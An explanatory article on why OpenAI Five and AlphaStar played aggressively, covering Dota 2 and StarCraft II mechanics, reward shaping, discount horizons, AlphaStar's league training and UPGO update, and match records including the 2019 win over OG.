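# Aggressive play and imposed action limits in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

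## The two games and how the agents were trained

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were programs that learned to play competitive video games at a professional level. The AI company OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game usually played one against one. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Later that year AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, and stood above 99.8% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

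Both agents favoured early, risky attacks at some stage of their training, and both developers limited their agents to roughly human speed. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the games.

### Dota 2

Each team in Dota 2 defends a base in one corner of a square map and wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them in a constant stream.

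Heroes start weak. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns them gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves abilities. A hero who struggles against one creep early on can often kill many with a single blow by the end. A hero who dies stays out of play until a timer runs down, unless the player pays gold to return immediately (a "buyback"). Until the hero returns, the team fights short-handed, so one death can lead to the loss of a tower. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

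A team can spread out and collect gold from the creeps, which players call farming, or it can group up to hunt heroes and take towers. Grouping up reduces the team's income, because five heroes in one lane leave the resources of the other two lanes uncollected. The attack is worth the lost income if it ends in kills and fallen towers. If the enemy avoids the fight and keeps farming, the attackers fall behind in gold and face stronger heroes later.

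### StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. The player starts with a small base and a few workers. Workers gather resources, which the player uses for more workers, new buildings, research and an army that can grow to hundreds of units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals and colleagues say a typical game lasts about ten minutes. Opposing units stay hidden until the player's own units see them, so players send scouts.

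In StarCraft II, choosing between attack and economy means choosing what to spend resources on. A new worker earns back its cost over the following minutes, while a soldier does so only by destroying something. A player who rushes (attacks in the opening minutes) builds fewer workers to get an army early, hoping to find the opponent unprepared. In one well-known rush, the attacker builds Photon Cannons, Protoss buildings that shoot, close to the enemy's base. A defender who scouts the rush in time and survives it usually has the better economy afterwards.

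No plan is best against every other, which matters for training as well as for play. Very roughly, a rush beats a player who builds only workers, a solid early defence beats the rush, and a player who builds only workers outgrows one who spent resources on a defence that wasn't needed. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason.

### Learning from wins and losses

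In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that chooses the actions) receives a number called the reward when something good or bad happens. The agent's policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and assigns a probability to each possible next action. After each stretch of play, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than expected more probable, and those that led to less reward less probable. Nobody marks individual moves as right or wrong. Over very many games, the policy shifts towards the kind of play that earned reward against the opponents it met.

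An early attack by such an agent is therefore evidence about its training. Either attacking early worked in the games the agent had played, or the agent started out with the habit and training didn't remove it.

In self-play the agent plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. The drawback is that the agent can forget how to beat earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is beaten by a successor that has learned paper, which is beaten by one that has learned scissors, and eventually a later version plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but there is no overall improvement. The usual remedy is to keep old versions and play against them too, which both teams did in different ways.

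### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five started from random play. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that an early version's heroes at first wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they were farming and contesting the middle lane, and with much more training they attacked together as a group of five. The version that beat OG came from a single ten-month training run that began on 30 June 2018. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. The system gave each past version a score and lowered it whenever the current agent beat that version, so the agent more often played old versions it still had trouble beating.

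A game of Dota 2 contains about 20,000 decisions for each hero, and a single reward signal at the end does little to show which ones mattered. Berner and colleagues therefore used a shaped reward, in which the agent was rewarded for winning and also gained or lost reward for events during the game, such as gaining gold, losing a hero or destroying a tower.

OpenAI Five's developers used data from human games only to vary the items that heroes bought during training, drawing the extra items from those people usually buy for each hero. But they relied on their own knowledge of the game to choose which events to reward, and they wrote fixed rules for some decisions. They also changed the game version, the network and the available actions more than twenty times during the run without restarting training. These changes, as well as greater skill, may therefore help explain a change in the agent's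 style between 2018 and 2019.

### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar first learned by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues collected recordings of 971,000 human games, called replays, from players in the top 22% of the ranking. For each race, they trained a network to predict each of the player's actions, then refined it on 16,000 winning replays from much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before it learned from its own wins and losses.

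AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning, with a simpler reward than OpenAI Five's: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for kills or resources themselves. Training also kept AlphaStar close to human play by penalizing it whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's and, in some games, by giving it extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first buildings and units) taken from a human replay.

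The final agent's skill depended heavily on this human data. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the method on a rating scale where a program that never acts scores 0. The version with all the human data reached 1,540. The version with none reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The experiment used much less training than the full agent had, so it does not prove that StarCraft II cannot be learned from scratch.

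AlphaStar trained in a league, a population of agents that played one another, rather than through plain self-play. Twelve agents were learning at any one time. Three were main agents, one for each race, and nine were exploiters trained to find weaknesses. The league regularly saved frozen copies as further opponents, and had created almost 900 after 44 days.

A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play, 50% on frozen opponents, and the remaining 15% on opponents it had forgotten how to beat and earlier exploiters. Each frozen opponent was weighted by (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the probability that the agent beats it and a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time had a weight of 0.25 and one that it beat nine times in ten had a weight of 0.01, so the agent met the harder opponent 25 times as often. Under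 this rule, a main agent would gain little from a rush that worked only on unprepared opponents, since most of its games were against opponents that could punish it.

The two agents were trained differently, so their aggressive play needs different explanations. AlphaStar could have learned to rush from the people it imitated. OpenAI Five had no replays to copy, so its habits must have come from self-play, the shaped reward and the rules its developers wrote.

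### What each agent saw and controlled

OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, one for each hero. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 values, including positions, health, and the time until an ability was ready again. Berner and colleagues took care to include only information that a human player could also obtain. The agent received all of it at once, while a human has to click around the map and through menus to find it.

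The agent played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts controlled which items were bought, which of them a hero kept ready for use, the order in which abilities improved, and the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. The network handled movement, fighting and the use of abilities and items. It could choose when to fight and when to farm, but it could not buy cheaper equipment to fight sooner.

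AlphaStar played the full game, and its network made every decision throughout. It saw an overview map and a list of visible units. The final version also had to move a camera, as people do, and couldn't see details of enemy units outside the camera's view. It still had some advantages over people, such as being able to select any group of its units more flexibly, wherever they were. Vinyals and colleagues contrast AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which had simplified rules, hard-coded parts and no camera.

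The AlphaStar announced in January 2019 was a different, preliminary agent. It played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, did not have to use a camera, and had looser limits on how fast it could act, so evidence about its speed does not apply to the Grandmaster version.

### Three meanings of "aggressive"

People call a player aggressive for attacking early, accepting bad trades, or acting very fast. These behaviors often occur together but have different causes.

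Tempo is how early and how often a player forces fights or attacks instead of gathering resources. OpenAI observed high tempo in its June 2018 agent, which grouped its heroes to destroy towers before the opposing team could organise a response.

A trade is an exchange of losses, and it is even or losing for a player who immediately loses as much as the enemy or more. DeepMind describes AlphaStar agents that sacrificed two Oracles, a type of Protoss unit, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy. That might be a losing trade if only destroyed units are counted, but it still benefits the player if the opponent misses out on more resources over the next few minutes than the Oracles took to build.

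Some trades and some early attacks are also high-variance, meaning that they widen the spread of possible outcomes. Whether that is wise depends on who is ahead. Suppose a team expects to be 1,000 gold behind at the deciding fight, the actual gap is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 1,000, and whoever has more gold wins. The team then wins about 16% of the time. A gamble that doubles the standard deviation without changing the average raises its chance to about 31%. For a team that is 1,000 gold ahead, the same gamble cuts the chance of winning from 84% to 69%. Risky play may therefore be sound for a losing side, but a winning side needs some other reason for it.

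The effect of acting fast is clearest in micro, the quick and precise control of individual units in a fight. A typical example is pulling a wounded soldier out of range just before it dies while the others keep shooting. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, notes that faster commands can make units more effective in battle, but that players who put too much effort into controlling them may fall behind in economy. A speed limit directly affects micro, but it makes early attacks less attractive only when they depend on fine control, since a player can launch a rush with few commands or defend with many.

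### Measuring speed

Actions per minute (APM) is the number of commands a player gives the game in a minute, including repeated ones. Selecting a unit and ordering it to move both count. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page in a player-maintained wiki, says there is no standard way of counting. Players can also inflate the figure by repeating commands. Right-clicking the same spot ten times in a second adds ten actions but moves the unit only once. Effective actions per minute (EPM) is the game's own count with redundant commands removed, so the ten clicks count as one. In DeepMind's chart of the preliminary matches, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch averaged 678 APM, but DeepMind later added a note that rapid-fire keys had raised his figure. AlphaStar's actions complicate the count further because one of them could combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game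 could count as up to three actions.

Reaction time is the delay between an event in the game and the first action that can respond to it. For example, a player's hero might turn to run 250 milliseconds after an enemy hero steps into view, a delay that Berner and colleagues give as typical for people responding to something they see. They treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2 and APM as the main measure in games like StarCraft, where a player must keep giving orders to many units.

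## What the rewards made worth risking

### Risk when only winning counts

If the final lead follows a roughly normal distribution, an agent that maximises only its chance of winning is maximising Φ(*m*/*s*). Here *m* is the expected final lead, *s* is its standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. In the earlier gold example, the gamble doubled *s* from 1 to 2, which cut the chance of winning from 84% to 69% at *m* = +1 and raised it from 16% to 31% at *m* = −1.

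A gamble can be right even if it lowers the average result. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) applies the formula to sports and concludes that a team should pick the strategy with the largest *m*/*s*. A side that expects to finish 2 points behind with a spread of 2 has the same chance of winning as one that expects to finish 1 behind with a spread of 1. In one of the paper's basketball examples, a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Switching to three-pointers lowers its expected score by 10% but increases the variance by 90%. Against a slightly better opponent, the team should switch once it trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions to go.

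The spread of outcomes matters less early in a game. Skinner points out that an expected advantage grows in proportion to the number of plays left, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. If an agent that maximises its chance of winning attacks in the opening minutes, the most likely reason is that attacking did better on average against the opponents it faced in training.

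In self-play, two copies of the same agent are equally strong, so *m* is about 0 at the start and the chance of winning is 50% whatever the spread. An opening that amounts to a coin toss therefore doesn't lower the agent's chance of winning. The same opening is a mistake against a weaker opponent, whom the agent would beat by playing patiently, but games against an equal do nothing to correct it.

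### OpenAI Five's reward table

OpenAI Five's reward covered much more than winning. Berner and colleagues drew it up once, at the start of the project, and made only minor changes when the game's rules changed. These are the entries that matter most for risk:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
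| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first, second or third tower in a lane | 2.25, 3 or 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero, before gold and experience | −0.6 | The hero who gets the kill |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
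| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |

A kill brings gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own. Berner and colleagues thought these rewards were already very high, so they gave the kill itself a reward of −0.6 to lower the total.

Attacking towers is well rewarded compared with farming. The first tower in a lane gives each of the five heroes 2.25, as much as 375 gold would. Landing the killing blow on a creep gives a hero about 0.4 in all, so the tower is worth between five and six creeps to every hero on the team. Even a failed attack can earn reward, because two-thirds of a building's reward comes gradually as the building loses health, and only the last third depends on its fall. If five heroes take off half of the first tower's health and then run away, each keeps 0.75.

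Training also subtracted the five enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. Destroying a tower therefore lowers the defenders' reward as much as it raises the attackers'. An even exchange, such as one hero for one hero with equal gold and experience on both sides, earns about zero reward, so the table gives no reason to seek even trades for their own sake.

### The time factor

All these rewards except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. The training system multiplied each by 0.6^(*T*/10 min), where *T* is the time since the game began. A first tower was worth 2.25 to each hero at the start, 1.35 after ten minutes, 0.81 after twenty and 0.29 after forty.

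Berner and colleagues added the factor to balance the training signal. Heroes become so much stronger during a game that the later stages produce far more gold, kills and destroyed buildings. Without this correction, the algorithm would have concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening.

The factor still affects what is worth doing, because it penalises delay. Taking a tower at minute 15 instead of minute 10 forfeits 23% of the reward. The factor applies equally to gold and towers, so at any given moment it does not favour attacking over farming. It also makes winning count for more, relative to other rewards, as the game goes on. At the start, a barracks is worth 6 and a win 5. After forty minutes, the barracks is worth 0.78 and the win is still worth 5, so the reward is closer to that of an agent for which only winning counts.

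### Health, and a duel worth fighting

The reward for health changed fastest when a hero was close to death. For a hero with a fraction *x* of its full health, the value was (*x* + 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴)/2, multiplied by the weight of 2 from the table. The expression rises from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for a healthy one, and is five times as steep at the bottom as at the top. With the weight applied, losing the first tenth of its health lowers a hero's reward by 0.10, compared with 0.44 for the last tenth. The developers wrote this incentive for caution by hand, and Berner and colleagues say they never tuned it.

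A worked example shows how these prices combine. Suppose a hero with 20% of its health left can either retreat or fight an enemy hero who also has 20% left. Exactly one of them will die in the fight, and a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience. Winning earns the hero 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, less 0.6 for the kill, which makes 1.8. Losing costs 1 for the death and 0.79 for the remaining health, which makes 1.79. If retreating earns nothing, the hero should fight when its chance of success *p* satisfies

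1.8*p* > 1.79(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 50%. Subtracting the enemy's reward leaves this result unchanged, because the enemy stands to win and lose the same amounts.

A hero loses 3 in reward by dying at full health, compared with 1.79 when weak. Its break-even chance at full health against the same weakened enemy is 57%, counting the enemy's rewards as well. So the health term discourages a hero from becoming weak, but once the hero is weak, it loses less by dying. That would make low-health attacks more attractive than they look to a player who considers only the danger of dying.

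The example assumes that retreat is safe, that the survivor loses no health and that nobody else joins in. It also ignores the time the dead hero spends out of play, the towers its team may lose meanwhile, any reward for the health the hero returns with, and the effect on who wins. The time factor doesn't affect the result because both outcomes happen at the same moment.

Even so, the duel shows how the table differs from a reward for winning alone. Under the table, the break-even chance is 50% whatever the score, because the shaped rewards simply add up and the spread of outcomes doesn't matter. For an agent that maximises its chance of winning, the break-even chance depends on the score. If a duel moves the expected lead up or down by 0.5, with *s* = 1, a team that is ahead by 1 should fight only with at least a 62% chance of success, while a team that is behind by 1 should accept 38%.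 OpenAI Five could learn to treat a lead differently from a deficit only through the expected effect on later rewards, including the win.

### Sharing rewards among five heroes

How willing a hero is to die for its team depends on how much of the team's reward it receives. A setting called team spirit (τ) controlled this share. If a hero earned ρ itself and the team's average was ρ̄, it received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. At τ = 0 each hero received only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five received the team's average.

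Suppose one hero dies so that a teammate can make the kill from the example above. Leaving aside health and the enemy's rewards, the first hero earns −1 and the teammate earns 1.8, so the average over five heroes is 0.16. At τ = 0.3, where OpenAI Five's training began, the hero who dies receives −0.65, so training discourages the sacrifice. At τ = 1, where training ended, the same hero receives +0.16. The hero's reward for the sacrifice becomes positive when τ passes 0.86.

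The developers started with a low τ because a hero learns the basics of fighting faster when its reward depends on its own actions. In small experiments, τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later, but these experiments were too short to show it.

An item called Divine Rapier may show that risky play is harder to learn when heroes are rewarded individually. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. In 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch and found that its rating fell as its heroes began to use the item. They suspect that the Rapier made rewards vary so much that the agent could not learn to predict them, and that the original agent avoided the problem because it got the Rapier only after τ had reached 1.

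### The horizon

An agent's choices also depend on how much future rewards count. At each step of delay, the training algorithm multiplied a future reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon,

*H* = *T*/(1 − γ),

where *T* is now the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. A reward that lies *t* seconds ahead then has a weight of about *e*^(−*t*/*H*). During OpenAI Five's training, the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds.

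The difference is very large for a win that is 20 minutes away. Discounting also makes a quick win worth more than a slow one, so it can justify a gamble that ends the game sooner. The last column below gives the chance of winning that would make a gamble ending the game in ten minutes worth as much as a certain win in twenty. The calculation includes only the reward for winning and the equal penalty for losing.

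| Horizon | Weight of a win 20 minutes away | Break-even chance for the ten-minute gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.0000002% | Just over 50% |
| 180 seconds | 0.13% | 52% |
| 840 seconds | 24% | 74% |

With a 60-second horizon, a distant win had practically no effect on what the agent learned to do in the opening. The reward for destroying a tower within a minute kept at least 37% of its value. At this stage, the agent therefore learned the early game only from the shaped rewards, which included a large reward for destroying towers.

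Even with the final horizon of 840 seconds, OpenAI Five had some reason to hurry. An agent that maximises its chance of winning always prefers a certain win to a gamble, however long the win takes. Under OpenAI Five's discounted reward for winning, the gamble was the better choice if its chance of success was above 74%. For gold, towers and the other shaped rewards, the time factor acted as a second discount with a horizon of about 20 minutes. Together, the two discounts gave those rewards an effective horizon of about 8 minutes.

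A short horizon alone does not explain the early attacks. The June 2018 agent, which already grouped its heroes to take towers quickly, came from an earlier training run. OpenAI reported that γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 during that run, which means the horizon grew from about 67 seconds to more than 7 minutes. Habits from the start of training may have survived, but later training also gave weight to rewards more than a minute away.

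OpenAI interpreted the tower attacks as a sign of foresight, since heroes who group up give up gold now to control the map later. Berner and colleagues give the opposite explanation for a similar habit. At one stage their heroes preferred to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came, which the paper attributes to choosing higher short-term reward over the resources of the other lanes. The developers responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes in training and subtracting 0.15 from their reward for every second in the wrong one. At that rate, a hero loses 9 for a minute in the wrong lane, more than the table's reward for a win. A later test showed that the measure had made little difference.

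The reward table makes the second reading easier to accept, because each hero receives a reward as soon as a tower is damaged, so an agent can learn to attack towers without looking far ahead. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) provide better evidence of foresight in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. They trained a model to predict the agent's future goals from its network's internal state, and found signs of plans minutes before the agent carried them out.

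A bug may have given the June 2018 agent, which beat amateur teams, another reason to win quickly. OpenAI found several bugs in that version's code, one of which gave a large negative reward to a hero who reached level 25. Heroes normally reach that level only late in a long game, so an agent could avoid the penalty by winning sooner. OpenAI reported that training went better after it fixed the bugs, but did not report whether the agent then played more slowly.

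### Changing the horizon and removing the shaped reward

Two of Berner and colleagues' experiments bear on these explanations. In one, they took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several horizons, including the original one for comparison. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the agent they had all started from. The benefit continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, but each increase helped less than the one before.

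So the agent had been losing games because of the shorter horizon. However, the experiment measured only wins, and an agent could have won more by attacking less, choosing better moments to attack, or doing something else entirely. The last increase in the horizon was also not essential, since Rerun never went beyond 360 seconds and still beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games.

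In the other experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone, without the shaped reward, and with a horizon of one hour. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, and a side rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of the time. A program with hand-written rules scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. After watching some of the agent's games, Berner and colleagues thought it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

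This result is consistent with the idea that the shaped reward taught OpenAI Five its opening. It doesn't show that the reward made the opening more aggressive, because playing badly is not the same as playing patiently. The run was also small, and it changed both the reward and the horizon, which was 180 seconds for the comparison agent. OpenAI had also trained its earlier agent for one-against-one games with a reward only for winning and losing. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best version. One-against-one games have no group attacks, so this experiment can't show how the shaped reward affected them.

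OpenAI Five's shaped reward did not always track its chance of winning. While investigating a failed update, a member of the team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues think training missed this improvement because it barely changed the reward.

The reward explains OpenAI Five's tempo well. Destroying a tower earned every hero a reward, which was larger early in the game, and the discount made quick wins worth more than slow ones. High team spirit can also explain why a hero would sacrifice itself for a teammate's gain. The reward explains recklessness much less well, because deaths and lost health reduced it and the enemy's gains counted against the team. If the agent took fights that left it too far behind to recover, the cause may be the short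 horizon, the equal opponents of self-play, or poor judgement at that stage of training. Berner and colleagues call the shaped reward only a likely influence on the style. They did not train otherwise identical agents with and without the time factor or the tower rewards and compare how early they attacked.

### AlphaStar's reward and the upgoing update

AlphaStar's reward for the result of a game was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing added or subtracted for events during the game. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount it, so a win after five minutes was worth as much as a win after thirty. Leaving draws aside, the expected reward is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the chance of winning, so maximising the expected reward also maximises the chance of winning. To maximise this reward alone, AlphaStar should gamble when behind and play safe when ahead, as in the model at the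 start of this section. It should rush only when rushing wins more often.

The training method could still affect which risky plans the agent learned. During training, AlphaStar estimates the expected result from each position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Each action is then judged by whether it leads to a better or worse result than this estimate. But a good plan can fail because of a mistake much later, and training would then discourage the plan along with the mistake.

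Vinyals and colleagues added the upgoing policy update (UPGO) to deal with plans of this kind. It scores the action at step *t* with a return *G*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at that step:

- *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *G*ₜ₊₁ if the next action turns out at least as well as expected;
- *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ if it turns out worse.

UPGO follows the game forward as long as each action raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged. At the first action that turns out worse than expected and lowers the estimate, it stops and uses the estimate from just before that action.

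Suppose AlphaStar sends an early attack from an even position, where *V* = 0. The army arrives unseen and *V* rises to 0.4, but then the agent mishandles the fight and loses. The final result would give the decision to attack a return of −1, but UPGO stops counting before the mishandled fight and gives it 0.4. This makes the attack more likely, so the agent gets more chances to learn to carry it out. UPGO would also credit a slow economic plan that the agent spoiled ten minutes later, so it has no built-in preference for attacking.

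UPGO may be biased toward gambles. Suppose a move from an even position leads at once to a coin toss between certain victory (+1) and certain defeat (−1). The move's true average value is 0. UPGO records +1 when the toss goes well, but when it goes badly, UPGO stops before the toss and records 0. The recorded average is +0.5, so UPGO overvalues the gamble. UPGO does not distinguish a player's own mistake from bad luck or a good reply by the opponent, and it leaves out the damage in each case.

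This argument is based on the formula; Vinyals and colleagues did not measure whether UPGO made AlphaStar's play riskier. They used it alongside a more conventional update that does count the setbacks, which should limit any such effect. In a simplified setting with fixed opponents, they found that adding UPGO raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

The reward for winning therefore cannot explain a tendency towards short games in AlphaStar. The remaining possible causes are its opponents in the league and its human data. The human data could encourage rushes directly, through the extra reward for following a human build order. That reward covered the first 20 units and buildings and was active with a probability of 25%. When the build order came from a rush, the reward favoured rushing even if another opening would have won more often.

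## How OpenAI Five's aggression developed and how it fared

### From seeking fights to choosing them

OpenAI Five became more selective about fights as it trained. Berner and colleagues describe this change broadly, based on comments from its human opponents. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if the enemy avoided the fights, the agent fell too far behind to recover and often took more than 45 minutes to lose.

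The later agent still relied on group battles, but it pressed hard when it had a large advantage, and avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. It also began to concentrate gold in its strongest heroes, as human teams do.

Two habits of the final agent still looked risky. OpenAI Five sometimes attacked when its hero had little health, whereas people usually become cautious. Berner and colleagues thought it "seemed to have a very finely-tuned understanding" of when such an attack was worth the risk. It also used up items and used abilities with long cooldowns (the wait before a hero can use an ability again) sooner than human players, who tend to save these for a better opportunity.

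Neither habit is clear evidence of good judgement. As the earlier duel showed, the shaped reward could encourage low-health attacks even when they did not help win the game. A script at least partly explains the item use. Until a certain point in the game, it bought a replacement whenever the agent used up a healing or similar item, so the agent did not have to choose between replacing it and buying something else.

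Berner and colleagues warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously. They rely on players' impressions and give no counts of how often the agent fought when ahead or behind, or how often it won those fights.

A leading team can have good reason to attack, despite the rule that a side should avoid gambles when ahead and accept them when behind, because a lead also improves its odds in a fight. If better equipment gives the leading team a 75% chance of winning a duel, well above the 62% it needed in the earlier example, it should attack and the other team should stay away. The later OpenAI Five reportedly behaved this way.

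Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, who played against the agent for OG, described it differently. In LiquidDota's *Jerax*, an interview recorded after the April 2019 match, he said that the agent was willing to do more when it was behind and was very conservative when it was winning. He also said it could be very aggressive when it thought it was stronger. By "conservative", he may therefore have meant that the agent took few risks outside fights it expected to win. His remark about its play from behind is harder to reconcile with the paper, but he had little chance to see it losing, since it won both games.

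### What encouraged the early pressure

The June 2018 agent grouped up to take towers, and OpenAI reported that it also often gave up its own safe lane, the side of the map that was easier for it to defend, to control the enemy's. It ambushed enemy heroes who had moved too far forward. It also gave plenty of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually have low priority for both. This made the team's damage peak sooner, so it was better off winning before its opponents caught up.

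Some of this matched expert opinion. Trading safe lanes had become the prevailing tactic among professionals, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it from a professional team only after eight years of play.

The rules of the early matches also made constant attacks easier. In a normal game at the time, a team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. Until mid-August 2018, each of OpenAI Five's heroes had its own invulnerable courier. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so a wounded hero could go on attacking when it would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that the extra couriers had led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle".

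The couriers are therefore a second explanation for the early tempo, alongside the reward for towers. The agent then trained for eight more months with a single courier. It may have become more selective both because attacks were now harder to keep up and because it had become more skilful.

### Winning fast and losing slowly

Berner and colleagues published a record of major matches that allows a rough check of the claim that the early agent won fast or lost slowly. Times are in minutes and seconds, and "s" marks a game recorded as a surrender.

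| Date | Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Internal team | 15:15 (s), 20:51 | None |
| 6 June 2018 | Audience team | 31:33, 23:33 (s) | None |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of casters | 21:38 (s), 24:56 (s) | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 (s) | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | None | 52:29, 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | None |
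| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29 (s), 25:08 (s), 27:36 (s), 25:30 (s) | None |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | None |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | None |

From June to August 2018, OpenAI Five's seven wins lasted 22:07 on average and its five losses 44:20. Every win was shorter than every loss. If game length were unrelated to the result, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 792.

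The pattern is real but less extreme than described. Only two of the seven wins took less than 20 minutes, and three of the five losses took more than 45. The record omits a win within 14 minutes against audience volunteers on 5 August, which OpenAI (2018) reported.

OpenAI Five's losses may have been longer than its wins because of surrenders rather than an aggressive style. The human team surrendered in five of the seven early wins. If OpenAI Five played its lost games to the end, as it later did in public matches, that alone would make its losses longer, even if it played patiently.

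The opponents also differed. Four of the early wins came against OpenAI's internal team and an audience team, while four of the five losses came against professionals, who could be expected to survive longer. The three games against Team Secret are the best comparison because they were played on the same day under the same listed rules. OpenAI Five won one in 17:00 and lost the others in 48:46 and 38:55. These results fit the description, but they cover only three games, and Team Secret surrendered the one it lost.

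OpenAI Five lost to the casters largely because the audience chose its heroes and deliberately gave it a bad combination. OpenAI reported that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began and 17% at one later point.

At The International, the annual world championship, OpenAI Five's problem was turning a playable middle game into a win. Its losses there do not look like failed early gambles either. OpenAI said the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Synced (2018) reported that against paiN Gaming, the agent had more kills and slightly more resources in the middle of the game but failed to press its advantage and kept losing towers. The Register (2018) described the teams in the other game as roughly even at 23 minutes, before the humans won a series of fights and built a large lead in gold.

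The twelve wins from October 2018 onwards lasted 30:38 on average. The agent may have become more patient, but all twelve wins were against professional teams, compared with only one of the seven early wins. Without two 48-minute games against Team Lithium, the average is 27:02. Dota 2 also changed from version 7.13 to 7.21d over the whole record, and the June agent came from an earlier training run. Some of the times may be copying errors, because 31:33 appears three times and 20:51 twice.

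The stronger evidence of change is that OpenAI Five won those two 48-minute games, since in August it had lost every listed game that lasted more than 32 minutes. The record includes no defeats after August, so it cannot show whether the later agent still took a long time to lose. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International, although these games used the newer game version, which favoured the newer agent.

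### The games against OG

OG had a difficult season before the match, and one ranking placed them 11th at the time (Irpan, 2019). Irpan still thought OpenAI Five's win was no fluke, because it had also beaten other professional teams.

Before the first game, the two teams took turns choosing heroes, and OG's first choice raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. OG's next two choices raised it further. OpenAI Five killed an OG hero within ten seconds of the start, and within minutes its estimate stood at 80%, according to The Register (2019).

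Near minute 5, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the estimate fell. Near minute 18, OpenAI Five killed three OG heroes in a row, gathered its whole team in the middle lane and advanced on OG's base. Its estimate was now 95%. OG held out for another 20 minutes and conceded at 38:18.

JerAx thought OG's chances had been much better than the agent's estimate implied. He told LiquidDota that the 95% reflected a game against another copy of the agent. His objection is reasonable, since the network learned to predict results only from training games against versions of itself. Berner and colleagues found that their later agent, Rerun, gave similar estimates for the same game. But Rerun had also learned only from self-play, so the agreement doesn't show that either agent could predict its results against people.

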